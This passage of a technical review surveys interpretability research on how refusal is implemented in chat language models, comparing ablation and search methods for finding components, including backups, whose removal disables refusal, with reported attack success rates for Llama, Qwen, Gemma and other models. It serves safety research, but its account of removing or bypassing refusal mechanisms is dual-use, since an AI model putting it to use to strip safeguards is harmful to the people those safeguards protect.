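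Some ablations that seemed to suppress refusal were found to damage the model's coherence. In the small Qwen model, removing whole attention layers could bring the count of refusal phrases to zero, but the replies were gibberish. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* also tests Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, by removing each of its 40 attention layers in turn. Only one removal lowered the refusal rate substantially, from 100 to 69 per cent of 16 requests, and it also damaged coherence. The study did not ablate MLP layers, so it cannot rule out a compact mechanism there.

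The effect of the metric is clearest in OLMo-3, which normalises each component's output before adding it to the residual stream. A calculation that ignored this step overestimated the total contribution about threefold and put the MLP layers' share at 23 per cent. Accounting for the normalisation raised their share to 38 per cent. The disagreement over attention and MLP layers still needs a similar test that applies both measures to the same models and layers.

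Differences between model generations are the least tested explanation. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and most of the models with widely spread refusal are newer, but they also differ in family, size and training. In every pair that Weng and colleagues examined, chat training made the MLP layers write refusal more strongly overall, so heavier training in newer models might have made refusal less dependent on individual heads. Testing this would require running the same ablation, with the same prompts and judge, on successive releases from one family.

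## How can a search find a set when components back each other up?

Removing the highest-ranked heads left refusal intact in several models, but removing some other group of heads might have broken it. Checking every group is rarely possible, because a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs and about 3.3 × 10^23 sets of ten. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, about 2,050 ablation runs of Llama-3.1-8B, each covering 48 prompts, took 360 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, testing all pairs would take about 26 hours, and all sets of ten nearly two quadrillion years. Refusal experiments are even slower, because the model has to write out its replies and a judge has to read them.

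### How hard is the problem in principle?

Even when the number of combinations is huge, a clever algorithm might find a breaking set without checking most of them. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, investigated whether such algorithms can exist. One problem they studied is very close to the search for a breaking set: given a network, one input and a size limit, find a set of neurons within the limit whose removal changes the output. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows moderately with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

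Accepting an approximate answer does not help in general, because the hardness results also cover algorithms that guarantee a set only slightly larger than the smallest one and algorithms that are right only most of the time. Restricting the search to small sets in shallow networks does not help either. Trying every set of *k* neurons out of *n* takes roughly *n*^*k* tests, and under standard assumptions no algorithm can avoid an exponent that grows with *k*.

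These are worst-case results, so they do not show that any particular trained model is hard to search. They concern multilayer perceptrons, with each neuron treated as a separate component. Transformers contain such layers, so the results apply more directly to searches for neurons than to searches for attention heads. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

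Adolfi and colleagues also identify easier problems that are still useful, such as finding a *quasi-minimal* set, which has at least one essential member but may have many superfluous ones. Suppose that removing all 1,024 components breaks a behaviour. The researcher puts them in any order and removes the first 512. The next test removes more of the list if the behaviour survives and less if it breaks. Ten tests are enough to find a place in the list where one more removal breaks the behaviour. They use this kind of search for sufficient circuits, but the same reasoning applies to breaking sets.

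Checking a short list of suspected components for redundancy is also feasible. The number of tests depends on the length of the list, not the size of the model, so 20 components require at most about a million combinations.

### A model with five components

A toy model shows where the common search methods fail. Its behaviour needs (A or B) and (C or D), and a fifth component, E, helps a little. Each letter below is 1 if the component is present and 0 if it is removed:

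score = [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)] × [1 − (1 − c)(1 − d)] + 0.1e.

The intact model scores 1.1, and the behaviour counts as broken when the score falls below 0.5. Removing A and B together breaks it, and so does removing C and D together.

Removing E alone lowers the score by 0.1, and removing any other single component has no effect, so a ranking by single effects puts E first even though E belongs to neither minimal breaking set. *Forward greedy search*, which removes the component whose removal lowers the score most and then tests the others again, also starts with E. After that, removing any one of the remaining components has no further effect. If the search stops there, it returns {E} and the behaviour is intact. If it continues, it has to pick at random, and in a real model it might first remove hundreds of weak components like E.

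Denoising one component at a time also fails, because it starts with every component removed, and restoring A has no effect while C and D are both missing.

Real rankings have similar problems. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the four listed backup heads that behave most like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising. However, denoising gave low ranks to the heads that detect the repeated name, so neither ranking recovers the whole circuit.

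*Backward elimination* does better on the toy model. It starts with all five components removed and restores them one at a time, keeping each one restored only if the behaviour stays broken. If A is tested first, the behaviour stays broken because C and D are still missing, so A can remain. B can be restored for the same reason. Restoring C would complete the circuit and bring the behaviour back, so C stays removed, and so does D. E can be restored. The search ends with {C, D} removed after five tests.

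If C comes first, the same procedure ends with {A, B}. Both answers are correct, because a model can have more than one minimal breaking set. They share no components, so their intersection over union is 0. The choice of set also matters for protecting a model. If a developer froze only A and B during fine-tuning, C and D could still change, and damage to those two would still end the behaviour.

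Backward elimination is reliable only if removing more components never restores the behaviour. The name-completion circuit fails this condition because ablating all 144 heads does less damage than ablating the circuit's 26. Starting with everything removed is also awkward in a language model, because the output is nonsense. It is more sensible to start with a smaller set whose removal breaks the behaviour but leaves the text coherent.

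### Why gradients miss backups

Ablating components separately takes at least one run of the model per component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once, using two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to work out how the output responds to small internal changes. For each component,

estimated effect = (normal output − replacement output) × gradient,

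where the gradient is the change in the score per unit of change in the component's output.

In the toy model, the gradient for A is (1 − b) × [1 − (1 − c)(1 − d)]. While B is present, 1 − b is 0, so the estimated effect of A is also 0. The estimates for B, C and D are 0 for the same reason, and only E gets a positive estimate. Gradient estimates therefore miss components that have a perfect backup, just as single ablations do.

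*Integrated gradients* can help by scaling the components up from absent to present and averaging the gradient along the way. If all five components of the toy model are scaled up together, A, B, C and D each score 0.25 and E scores 0.1, which is a much better ranking. But the result depends on scaling the backups together. If only A is scaled up while B stays fully present, A still scores 0.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of redundancy inside a single attention head. A head gives each earlier token a score, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values. Suppose two tokens each have weight 0.5 and value 1, while a third has almost no weight and value 0. Ablating the score of one of the first two tokens shifts that token's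 weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Ablating both scores shifts the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

The gradient for the score of token *j* shows why the usual method fails:

gradient = s_j × Σ s_k (g_j − g_k), summed over every other token k,

where *s* is a token's weight and *g* is how strongly the model's output depends on that weight. The two leading tokens have the same *g*, so their difference is 0. The third token has a different *g*, but its weight is so small that it contributes almost nothing. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they tested, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset.

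Their method changes the backward pass in three ways. First, it flattens the attention weights, so 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The third token then has enough weight to affect the gradient. Second, it treats the normalisation divisor as fixed, which removes the self-repair that comes from rescaling. Third, it corrects double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If an input of 3 produces 4 × 3 = 12 and 5 × 3 = 15, their product is 180, and setting the input to 0 removes all 180. The ordinary gradient estimate is 360, so the method halves it.

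On a public benchmark for circuit searches, the corrected method averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the next best method that ran on every task. The two were about equal on the benchmark's other measure. However, the correction for redundant tokens seems to have contributed little. Edin and colleagues tested each correction by leaving it out, on the easier problem of finding which input words matter. On a question-answering dataset, leaving out this correction, the flattening, changed one accuracy measure by at most 0.06 in each of five models and improved it in two. Leaving out the correction for double counting lowered the same measure by 0.24 to 0.50.

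The flattening also solves a narrower problem than the one in the toy model. It handles tokens that can replace each other within one head, but would not reveal that a second head can replace the first. It also assumes that an upstream change always affects all the redundant tokens together, which Edin and colleagues call a naive assumption.

### Averaging over many removals

Because a component's importance depends on what else is missing, researchers can measure it in many contexts and take the average. The *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory, does this systematically. Remove all components one by one in a random order, record how much damage each removal adds, and average over all possible orders. In terms of the interaction terms *m*(T) from Möbius inversion,

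Shapley value of i = Σ m(T) / |T|, summed over every set T that contains i.

The Shapley value thus splits each interaction equally among its members. The toy model has a term of 0.1 for E, +1 for {A, B}, +1 for {C, D} and −1 for {A, B, C, D}. A, B, C and D therefore each have a Shapley value of 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25. E's is 0.1, so the four important components now rank above the weak one.

But the average does not show which components back each other up. A different model that needs (A or C) and (B or D) has the same Shapley values, but its minimal breaking sets are {A, C} and {B, D}. A researcher who removed two of the four top-ranked components at random would break the behaviour only a third of the time. In a large model, the average also includes many contexts in which half the components are already gone and the output is probably nonsense.

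Exact Shapley values require every subset of components, so researchers approximate them. One option is to keep only single and pairwise terms:

approximate value of i = m(i) + ½ × Σ m(i, j), summed over every other component j.

For the toy model, this gives A, B, C and D values of 0.5 each. The ranking is still right, but the values add up to 2.1 when the total damage is only 1.1. The approximation fails completely when each of three components can sustain a behaviour alone. Each has a true Shapley value of 1/3, but the only non-zero term involves all three, so the approximate values are all 0.

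In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) uses this approximation to decide which heads to remove from GPT-2. Each layer has 12 heads and therefore 4,096 subsets, so keeping only pairs greatly reduces the work. Removing the lowest-scoring 20 per cent of heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 when the same share was removed at random. When less than roughly 12 per cent was removed, random removal sometimes did better.

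The scores do not measure ablation damage, so they are a poor guide to backups. They also add the information that each pair of heads shares, but according to the paper's general formula they should subtract it. A head that duplicates others therefore gets a higher score, and the pruning tends to keep it, although it should be among the easiest to replace.

Some of the measured redundancy also seems to come from the sample size. In the language model BERT, almost every pair of heads in the first layer has a value of about 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of examples Bouchaffra used. If each head's pattern is different on every example, the formula gives exactly this logarithm for any pair, even if the heads are unrelated.

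### Removing one set first

*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses one chosen context instead of averaging over contexts. The researcher supplies a *primary set*, removes it, and looks for components whose effect has grown. If A is the primary set in the toy model, B's effect rises from 0 to 1. The effects of C, D and E do not change, so the search finds only B as a backup.

| Score in the toy model | A | B | C | D | E |
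|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation or gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value, up to pairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Growth after removing A | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a language model, the method measures how far an ablation moves the logits of the whole vocabulary. If *v_i* is the change in token *i*'s logit, *p_i* is the token's probability in the intact model and *v̄* is the average change weighted by those probabilities, then

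size of effect = Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)².

Subtracting the average matters because adding the same amount to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged. The score for a candidate *u* is

growth(u) = size of u's effect without the primary set − size of u's effect in the intact model.

The method averages each size over the test prompts. It needs no correct answers or gradients, and a component that matters equally in both conditions scores 0.

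The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of candidates. With GPT-2's three name movers as the primary set, 141 heads remain. Testing each with and without the primary set, plus one run with only the primary set removed, takes 2 × 141 + 1 = 283 runs over the prompts. Measuring every pairwise interaction with the name movers would take 567 runs and miss interactions that involve more than one name mover. The change in a candidate's effect when the primary set is removed includes every interaction term, of any order, that links the candidate to the set. But this method requires that the behaviour still work after the primary set is removed. Removing both A and B from the toy model would already break the behaviour, so no other component's effect could grow.

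### Why measurements of the intact model are not enough

The paper proves that some backups are invisible to a large class of scores. The proof constructs a model with a backup *b* and an irrelevant component *n*, both with an activation of 1. Its output is

logits = base + [q + (1 − q)b] × w,

where *w* is a pattern of logits that produces the behaviour, and *q* is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone. The component *n* does not appear in the formula.

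With the primary set present, the bracket equals 1 for any value of *b*, so ablating *b* has no effect and its gradient is 0, as for *n*. Once the primary set is ablated, the bracket equals *b*, so ablating *b* removes the behaviour, while ablating *n* still has no effect. A score that uses only a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model must therefore give *b* and *n* the same value.

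The proof does not cover scores that compare components with each other. One such score ranks heads by how closely their activity correlates with that of the name movers. It recovers the known backups almost as well as the conditional method does, without removing any components.

### Does it recover the known backups?

The main test used the eight heads listed as backups in GPT-2's name-completion circuit. Its measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen listed backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

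| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method, intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect without the name movers | 0.758 |
| Activity that varies with the name movers | 0.93 |
| Best gradient method, change between the two conditions | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the two effects instead of the difference | 0.984 |

Comparing the two conditions appears to matter more than how the effect is measured, since a gradient method does nearly as well when it makes the same comparison. Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads are listed backups, and only six of the top 20 are. Some of these apparent mistakes may be faults in the list of backups, because several heads on it hardly interact with the name movers.

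One control tested whether removing any equally harmful set would reveal the same heads. From 5,000 random trios, the researchers chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and effect on the output. When these trios were used as primary sets, the AUC averaged 0.40. With the name movers as the primary set and normalisation held fixed, the AUC rose to 0.983, so rescaling had not created the result.

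A search for backups and a search for the most damaging set can choose different heads. GPT-2 still gave the right name the higher score on 78 per cent of prompts after the name movers and the conditional method's top eight heads were removed, and on 71 per cent when the listed backups were removed in place of those eight. The best intact-state gradient method chose eight heads, none of them listed backups, but removing these with the name movers lowered the figure to 18 per cent. Removing them also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as removing the conditional method's choices did. A search for a set that breaks the behaviour might therefore succeed by damaging something that many behaviours share, without finding any backups.

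### Other models and the choice of primary set

No other model has a comparable list of known backups. The researchers therefore tested eight more models, from six families, on random token sequences that repeat. *Induction heads* help a model continue such a sequence by looking up what followed the current token when it appeared earlier. The four leading induction heads formed the primary set, and each search method added ten more heads.

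In all eight models, removing the conditional method's choices along with the primary set did more damage than removing random ones, with an average ratio of 6.70 when weighted by model family. But the ratio for the intact-state gradient method was 6.86, so the conditional method's large advantage in GPT-2 did not carry over. The test also measured total damage, which can come from heads that were already important and are not backups.

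A more direct test froze individual heads after ablating the primary set, to measure how much each head's response protected the behaviour. The growth score agreed with this measure in 11 of 12 experiments on GPT-2, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the method is better supported as a way to find the backups of one well-studied circuit than as a general measure of self-repair.

It also depends on the primary set the researcher supplies. Supplying only part of the set is not a serious problem, since a single name mover gave an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads is worse. Adding one to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

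For refusal, a head whose removal has a clear effect could serve as the primary set. When no single removal has any effect, as in the toy model, there is no reason to start with A. Trying every component as the primary set would mean testing all pairs.

### Searches that prove their results

Hadad and colleagues' searches for sufficient circuits can prove that a set is minimal, which none of the methods so far can do. They use *neural network verification*, in which a program proves that a property holds for every input in a region, whereas an ordinary test checks only a sample. The searches offer guarantees of four different strengths.

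| Guarantee | Meaning | Search | Tests for n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one member is essential | Repeated halving | About log n |
| Locally minimal | No single member is superfluous | Repeated backward elimination | Up to about n² |
| Subset-minimal | No group of members is superfluous | One pass of backward elimination, under a condition | n |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit exists | Hitting sets | Can grow exponentially |

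The condition for subset-minimality is that adding components never makes a working circuit fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds for circuits that stay accurate over a region of inputs and replacement activations, if any two partial sets of activations in the region can be combined. Natural activations may not meet this last requirement, as the earlier disc example shows.

The search for the smallest circuit uses the duality between circuits and blocking sets (another name for breaking sets). In the toy model, the minimal blocking sets are {A, B} and {C, D}, and a working circuit must contain at least one member of each. The smallest sets that do so are the model's smallest working circuits: {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}. The algorithm therefore removes single components, then pairs, then trios, and records which removals break the behaviour. It then computes the smallest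 *hitting set*, a set that contains at least one member of every recorded blocking set, and checks whether it works as a circuit. If it does, no smaller circuit exists; if it doesn't, its size is still a proven lower limit on the size of any working circuit.

For research on safeguards, the list of blocking sets may be more useful than the circuit, because it contains every minimal breaking set up to the size tested. Unlike backward elimination, the algorithm would find both {A, B} and {C, D}. Hadad and colleagues tested sets of up to three. A model with 1,024 heads has about 178 million sets of three, and each would need its own proof.

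Hadad and colleagues experimented with small image-recognition networks for tasks such as reading handwritten digits and traffic signs. Average circuit size ranged from about 5 to 66 neurons or image filters. Ordinary backward elimination, which checks only sampled inputs, took less than a second per circuit, but only 10 to 47 per cent of its circuits stayed accurate throughout a small region around those inputs. With the verified version, every circuit stayed accurate throughout that region, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find. They acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

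## How do searches for safety-critical sets handle interactions?

Searches with provable results are too slow for current chat models, so researchers use approximate searches to find safety-critical sets. These differ mainly in whether they score every component in the intact model or first remove part of the model, which determines which interactions they can detect.

### Scoring components in the intact model

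Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored every weight in two Llama-2 chat models separately. For an example consisting of a request and a reply,

score = |weight × gradient|,

where the gradient is the change in −log *p*(reply | request) per unit of change in the weight. The score estimates how much setting the weight to zero would change the model's tendency to give that reply. The researchers averaged it over two collections, one of refusals to harmful requests and one of replies to ordinary instructions.

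Many weights that matter for refusing also matter for writing sentences. When the researchers removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, Llama-2-7B-chat stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. They therefore subtracted one set from the other:

safety set = top weights for refusals − top weights for ordinary instructions.

Removing one such set, containing less than 3 per cent of the weights, ended nearly all refusals, and accuracy stayed above 0.5. The attack success rate may be too high, because any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success.

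Like other gradient estimates, this score misses weights that can fully compensate for each other's removal. To choose the size of the set, the researchers tried many cut-offs and measured the joint effect of removing each resulting set. These tests show that the group matters, but not how its members interact. The subtraction also leaves out any weight that refusal shares with ordinary language.

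Wei and colleagues then tested whether freezing these weights during fine-tuning would preserve refusals. With no weights frozen, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate to 94 per cent. Freezing the 48 per cent of weights with the highest safety scores made no difference, and freezing 67 per cent lowered the rate only to 89 per cent. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. Alternatively, refusal may also depend on weights outside the frozen set, like C and D in the toy model.

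Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked attention heads by how much each one writes along the refusal direction:

score = |head's output · refusal direction| / length of the refusal direction.

One study ranked attention heads separately for each of 50 harmful requests, then removed the top heads together. In four chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, removing a moderate number of heads substantially increased the share of harmful replies. In Qwen-7B-Chat, which has 1,024 heads, removing more of them made the model increasingly apologise and reply that it was not sure what the user meant.

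| Heads removed | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive replies | 0% | 0% | 4% | 36% | 46% |

Huang and colleagues interpret these replies as confusion rather than a recovery of the model's safeguards. A phrase search would have counted them as refusals because they start with "I'm sorry". A judge that looks only for harmful content would probably have counted them as safe. With either measure, removing more heads could seem to restore refusal. With around 200 heads removed, replies also became very short or incoherent.

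Ranking heads by their direct contributions works well if the contributions are additive and stay the same when other heads are removed. It misses backup heads that contribute little in the intact model, and heads that act mainly by passing information to later ones. The second omission may explain why Huang and colleagues found critical heads mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues found them mostly in early layers. If early heads detect harm and later components turn that signal into a refusal, a score based on the refusal direction will rank the later ones higher. The formula also ignores the sign of the contribution, so a head that works against refusal can rank as high as one that supports it.

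### Adding heads to a group

For one of their two scores, Zhou and colleagues measured how much ablating a head changed the model's next-token prediction on a single request. Ablating the top-scoring head for each request raised attack success from 4 to 64 per cent in Llama-2-7b-chat, and from 27 to 55 per cent in Vicuna-7b, which is built on the same base model.

The second score covers a whole collection of requests. The researchers recorded the model's final-layer state for every harmful request and calculated the main directions in which these states vary. They then ablated a head, recalculated the directions, and added up the angles between the old and new ones. A large total means the head strongly affects how the model represents harmful requests.

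The researchers' group search starts with the head that has the largest total angle. It then tests every other head together with the chosen one, adds the head that gives the largest total, and repeats. Building a group of five this way takes about 5,100 tests, compared with more than nine trillion for all possible groups of five. The search also compares angles instead of generating replies. The researchers put the time at six hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 850 for methods that generate full replies.

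This search can find a backup for a head it has already removed, which a ranking from the intact model cannot do. But its first choice still depends on single ablations, as in other forward greedy searches. It also looks for any change in the representation, whether or not the change weakens refusal. Zhou and colleagues assumed that the relevant interactions occur only between attention heads, so the search cannot find an MLP layer that compensates for a missing head.

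The table gives the increase in the attack success rate of Llama-2-7b-chat on JailbreakBench, one of their collections of harmful requests.

| Choice of heads and type of ablation | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group search, attention blurred | +0.58 | +0.65 | +0.68 | +0.62 | +0.63 |
| Group search, output shrunk | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
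| Ranking per request, attention blurred | +0.62 | +0.46 | +0.39 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Ranking per request, output shrunk | +0.03 | +0.18 | +0.41 | +0.45 | +0.44 |

With the group search and blurred attention, the increase in attack success peaks at three heads. Nonsense counts as a failed attack, so the peak may be where ablating more heads starts to lose more attacks to incoherence than it gains from fewer refusals. In Vicuna-7b, the peak came at three heads on JailbreakBench but at two on another collection.

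The effect of shrinking heads' outputs also depends on how the heads were chosen. Shrinking the outputs of the groups found by the group search had no effect, but doing the same to the top three heads for each request raised attack success by 0.41.

### Does the group result show an interaction?

The group results alone do not show whether the heads interact. In the first row of the table, one head raises attack success by 0.58 and two raise it by 0.65, so the interaction is

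0.65 − 0.58 − D(B) = 0.07 − D(B),

where D(B) is the effect of ablating the second head alone. If that effect is zero, the damage is slightly super-additive. If it is 0.07, the heads do not interact, and if it is 0.30, the damage is clearly sub-additive. Zhou and colleagues did ablate all 1,024 heads individually and found that most had a negligible effect. However, they present the results as a heat map and do not list the effects of the heads that joined the group later.

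The last row gives a stronger hint of super-additive damage. Ablating the top-ranked head raises attack success by only 0.03, while ablating three heads together raises it by 0.41. If neither of the other two heads raises it by more than 0.03 alone, the single effects add up to at most 0.09, leaving at least 0.32 for interactions. This assumption is plausible but uncertain, because the heads are ranked by changes in the next-token prediction, not in attack success. A refusal threshold could produce the same pattern even if no head compensates for another.

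Researchers could determine how a group of three heads interacts with only seven ablations (each head alone, each pair, and all three together). They would measure both the margin for refusing and the attack success rate after each ablation. A group of five heads would need 31 ablations.

In the third row, also removing the second-ranked head lowers the increase from 0.62 to 0.46, either because more replies are incoherent or because the second removal restores some refusals. The group search shows no such drop, perhaps because it accounts for the heads already removed. But it also uses a different score, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing heads as a group.

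### Dormant refusal features

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (AAAI 2026) gives more direct evidence of an interaction in refusal. The researchers studied sparse-autoencoder features in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each harmful request, they collected the features whose directions were closest to the refusal direction, whether or not the request activated them. They kept adding features until ablating all of them made the model comply.

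They then pruned the pool in small random blocks. With the untested features still ablated, they switched one block back on and measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot". If the probability changed enough, they kept the block. They ran this process with three random seeds and kept only the features that survived all three runs. This helps remove irrelevant features, which can survive one run by sharing a block with an important feature but are less likely to survive all three.

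However, requiring agreement between seeds can also remove backups. In the published algorithm, every tested block stays switched on, even if the search rejects it. Suppose two features form an OR gate and fall into different blocks. Switching on the first restores the refusal, so the search keeps it. Switching on the second then changes nothing, so the search rejects it. If the order is random, the same feature comes first in all three runs only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the final set contains neither feature. With an AND gate, the search instead keeps only the feature it tests last.

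The pruned sets contained 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma, over 861 harmful requests. The paper's results tables mix counts and fractions, listing an "attack success rate" of 71 before ablation and 0.70 afterwards for Llama, and of 4 and 0.33 for Gemma. The first number in each pair must be a count, because if 71 were a percentage, ablation would have had almost no effect in Llama. On this reading, ablation raised attack success from 8 to 70 per cent in Llama and from 0.5 to 33 per cent in Gemma.

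Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features ended no refusals in Llama and only five in Gemma, so the selected features do matter for refusal. But they are not specific to refusal, because ablating them in Llama also raised the prediction error on general text from 2.46 to 3.35. Erasing the refusal direction left that error at 2.46.

The researchers then found that many of the selected features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the requests for which the search had selected them. When they ablated only the active features, the number of successful attacks fell from about 603 to 372 in Llama and from about 284 to 103 in Gemma, even though setting an inactive feature to zero should have no effect.

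These figures make it possible to calculate an interaction between the active and the dormant features. If ablating the dormant features alone does nothing, the interaction is the number of attacks that succeed only when both groups are ablated, divided by the number of requests:

Llama: (603 − 372) / 861 = +0.27,

Gemma: (284 − 103) / 861 = +0.21.

A refusal threshold alone cannot explain this result, because removing a feature that stays at zero cannot reduce the margin for refusing. The dormant features must have become active when the other features were removed. By contrast, Erramilli's additive model of refusal in Qwen predicted the effects of combined interventions well, but it was not tested on features that were inactive in the intact model.

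Scores from the intact model would miss these features. The pruning search could find them because it chose candidates by direction and tested them with other candidates removed.

It is less clear whether these features are backups for detecting harm. In Llama, 74 per cent of them became active on special tokens that frame the conversation, and about 97 per cent of those did so on the marker that opens the text. The model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so its state at this first marker contains no information about the request. Features that become active there may be responding to the disturbance caused by the ablation rather than to the loss of a harm signal.

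Gemma's dormant features became active on a wider range of tokens, and some of them seem to promote refusal. When the researchers forced them to high values during harmless requests, Gemma produced a refusal that described meditation as illegal. The same test on Llama produced mostly repetitive text.

According to the paper, this follow-up covered only requests on which ablating the dormant features alone had an effect, yet ablating features with zero activation should never have an effect. The researchers may have checked for activity on only some of the tokens. If so, some "dormant" features were active on other tokens, and the calculated interactions are too high.

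### Co-activation is a different kind of interaction

To find further features, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* uses a *factorisation machine*, a statistical model that makes predictions from single features and pairs of features:

prediction = constant + Σ w_i x_i + Σ (v_i · v_j) x_i x_j.

Here *x_i* is the activation of feature *i*, *w_i* is its individual weight, and *v_i* is a short list of numbers that the model learns for that feature. The dot product *v_i · v_j* gives the interaction between features *i* and *j*, so the model has far fewer numbers to learn than if every pair had its own.

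The formula resembles a Möbius expansion that stops at pairs, but it predicts whether a prompt is harmful. The researchers trained it on activations from the intact model, and it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with 98 per cent accuracy. A large pairwise term therefore means that the joint activity of two features helps to identify a harmful prompt, but it does not measure the effect of removing both features. The factorisation machine also learns nothing about a feature that is always inactive in its training data, because every term containing that feature is zero.

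The researchers selected new features whose vectors pointed in a similar direction to those already found. This comparison ignores the vectors' magnitudes, so even a pair with a tiny interaction term can rank highly. Adding the new features to the active ones brought attack success to 61 per cent in Llama and 31 per cent in Gemma, recovering most of the loss from leaving out the dormant features.

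A linear probe did much worse than the factorisation machine, which the paper takes as evidence that refusal features interact nonlinearly. Ablating the features with the largest probe weights ended refusals on only 101 requests in Llama. But the comparison is uneven, because only the factorisation machine's selection began with features already known to affect refusal.

Other ablations in the study give better evidence of an interaction. Ablating the active features from the pruned sets made Llama comply with 372 requests. Ablating only the newly added features was enough for 330 of these, and it reduced the activation of the original features that remained active by an average of 81 per cent. The new features therefore seem to feed the original ones, as in an AND gate. On those 330 requests, removing either group ends the refusal, so the interaction is −1. In Gemma, ablating the new features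 alone led to compliance with only eight requests and barely affected the original features.

### Learning the whole set at once

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains an on-off switch for every head and neuron instead of ranking components. It trains two sets of switches together, with a penalty for overlap between them. One set defines a small circuit that should refuse harmful requests by itself, and the other defines a remainder that should stop refusing but keep its other abilities.

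Group effects directly influence this search because each training step runs the model with the current switch settings. Once training switches off a component, its backup can receive a gradient, so the search can find the backup too.

The researchers compared sets made from different kinds of component in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose original attack success rate was 0.8 per cent.

| Components available to the search | Share removed | Attack success rate |
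|---|---|---|
| Heads and neurons | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% |
| Heads only | 8.89% of heads | 60.2% |
| Neurons only | 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% |

Removing the neurons-only set was nearly as effective at breaking safety as removing the larger mixed set. If the mixed set contains all of those neurons, most of its other members are unnecessary for this effect. If it does not, the model has at least two different sets whose removal breaks safety. The mixed set is therefore not a unique, minimal safety circuit. Removing it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69.7 to 64.2.

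Yu and colleagues also report that a circuit with 0.32 per cent of the heads and 1.38 per cent of the neurons is enough to maintain refusals, because its attack success rate was zero. This is weak evidence, since a model that has lost more than 98 per cent of its components may produce no harmful answers only because it cannot write coherent text. They themselves attribute a low attack success rate in another experiment to a collapsed model.

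The study does not report interaction terms. Calculating one for the mixed set would take two more ablations, one of only its heads and one of only its neurons. The interaction term is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of those two effects.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* checks its chosen sets by leaving one component at a time out of the intervention and recording how far attack success falls. This finds backups that single ablations miss, because when two components back each other up, sparing either one restores the refusal and both appear important. If the components work in series, however, sparing one changes nothing because the other is still impaired. Both then appear unnecessary, even though at least one must stay in the set.

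### Which interactions can each search detect?

| Search | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: weight scores | The total effect of the chosen set | Backups, and weights shared with ordinary tasks |
| Huang and colleagues: refusal-direction ranking | The total effect of the top heads | Backups, and heads that act through later components |
| Zhou and colleagues: group search | Heads that matter more once earlier choices are gone | Pairs in which neither head matters alone, and compensation by MLP layers |
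| *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*: block pruning | Features that become active after others are ablated | Redundant features whose selection depends on the order of testing |
| *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*: factorisation machine | Features whose joint activity signals a harmful prompt | Dormant features, and the effect of removing a pair |
| Yu and colleagues: learned switches | Combinations that change the training objective | Which members of the final set interact, and in which direction |

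The first two searches are the most likely to overlook backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked the known backups in GPT-2 far better by comparing each head's effect before and after removing the name movers. Llama-2-7b-chat would be a good model for trying this comparison on refusal, because ablating one head has a large effect but leaves some refusals intact.

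## Are the sets stable across datasets and repeated searches?

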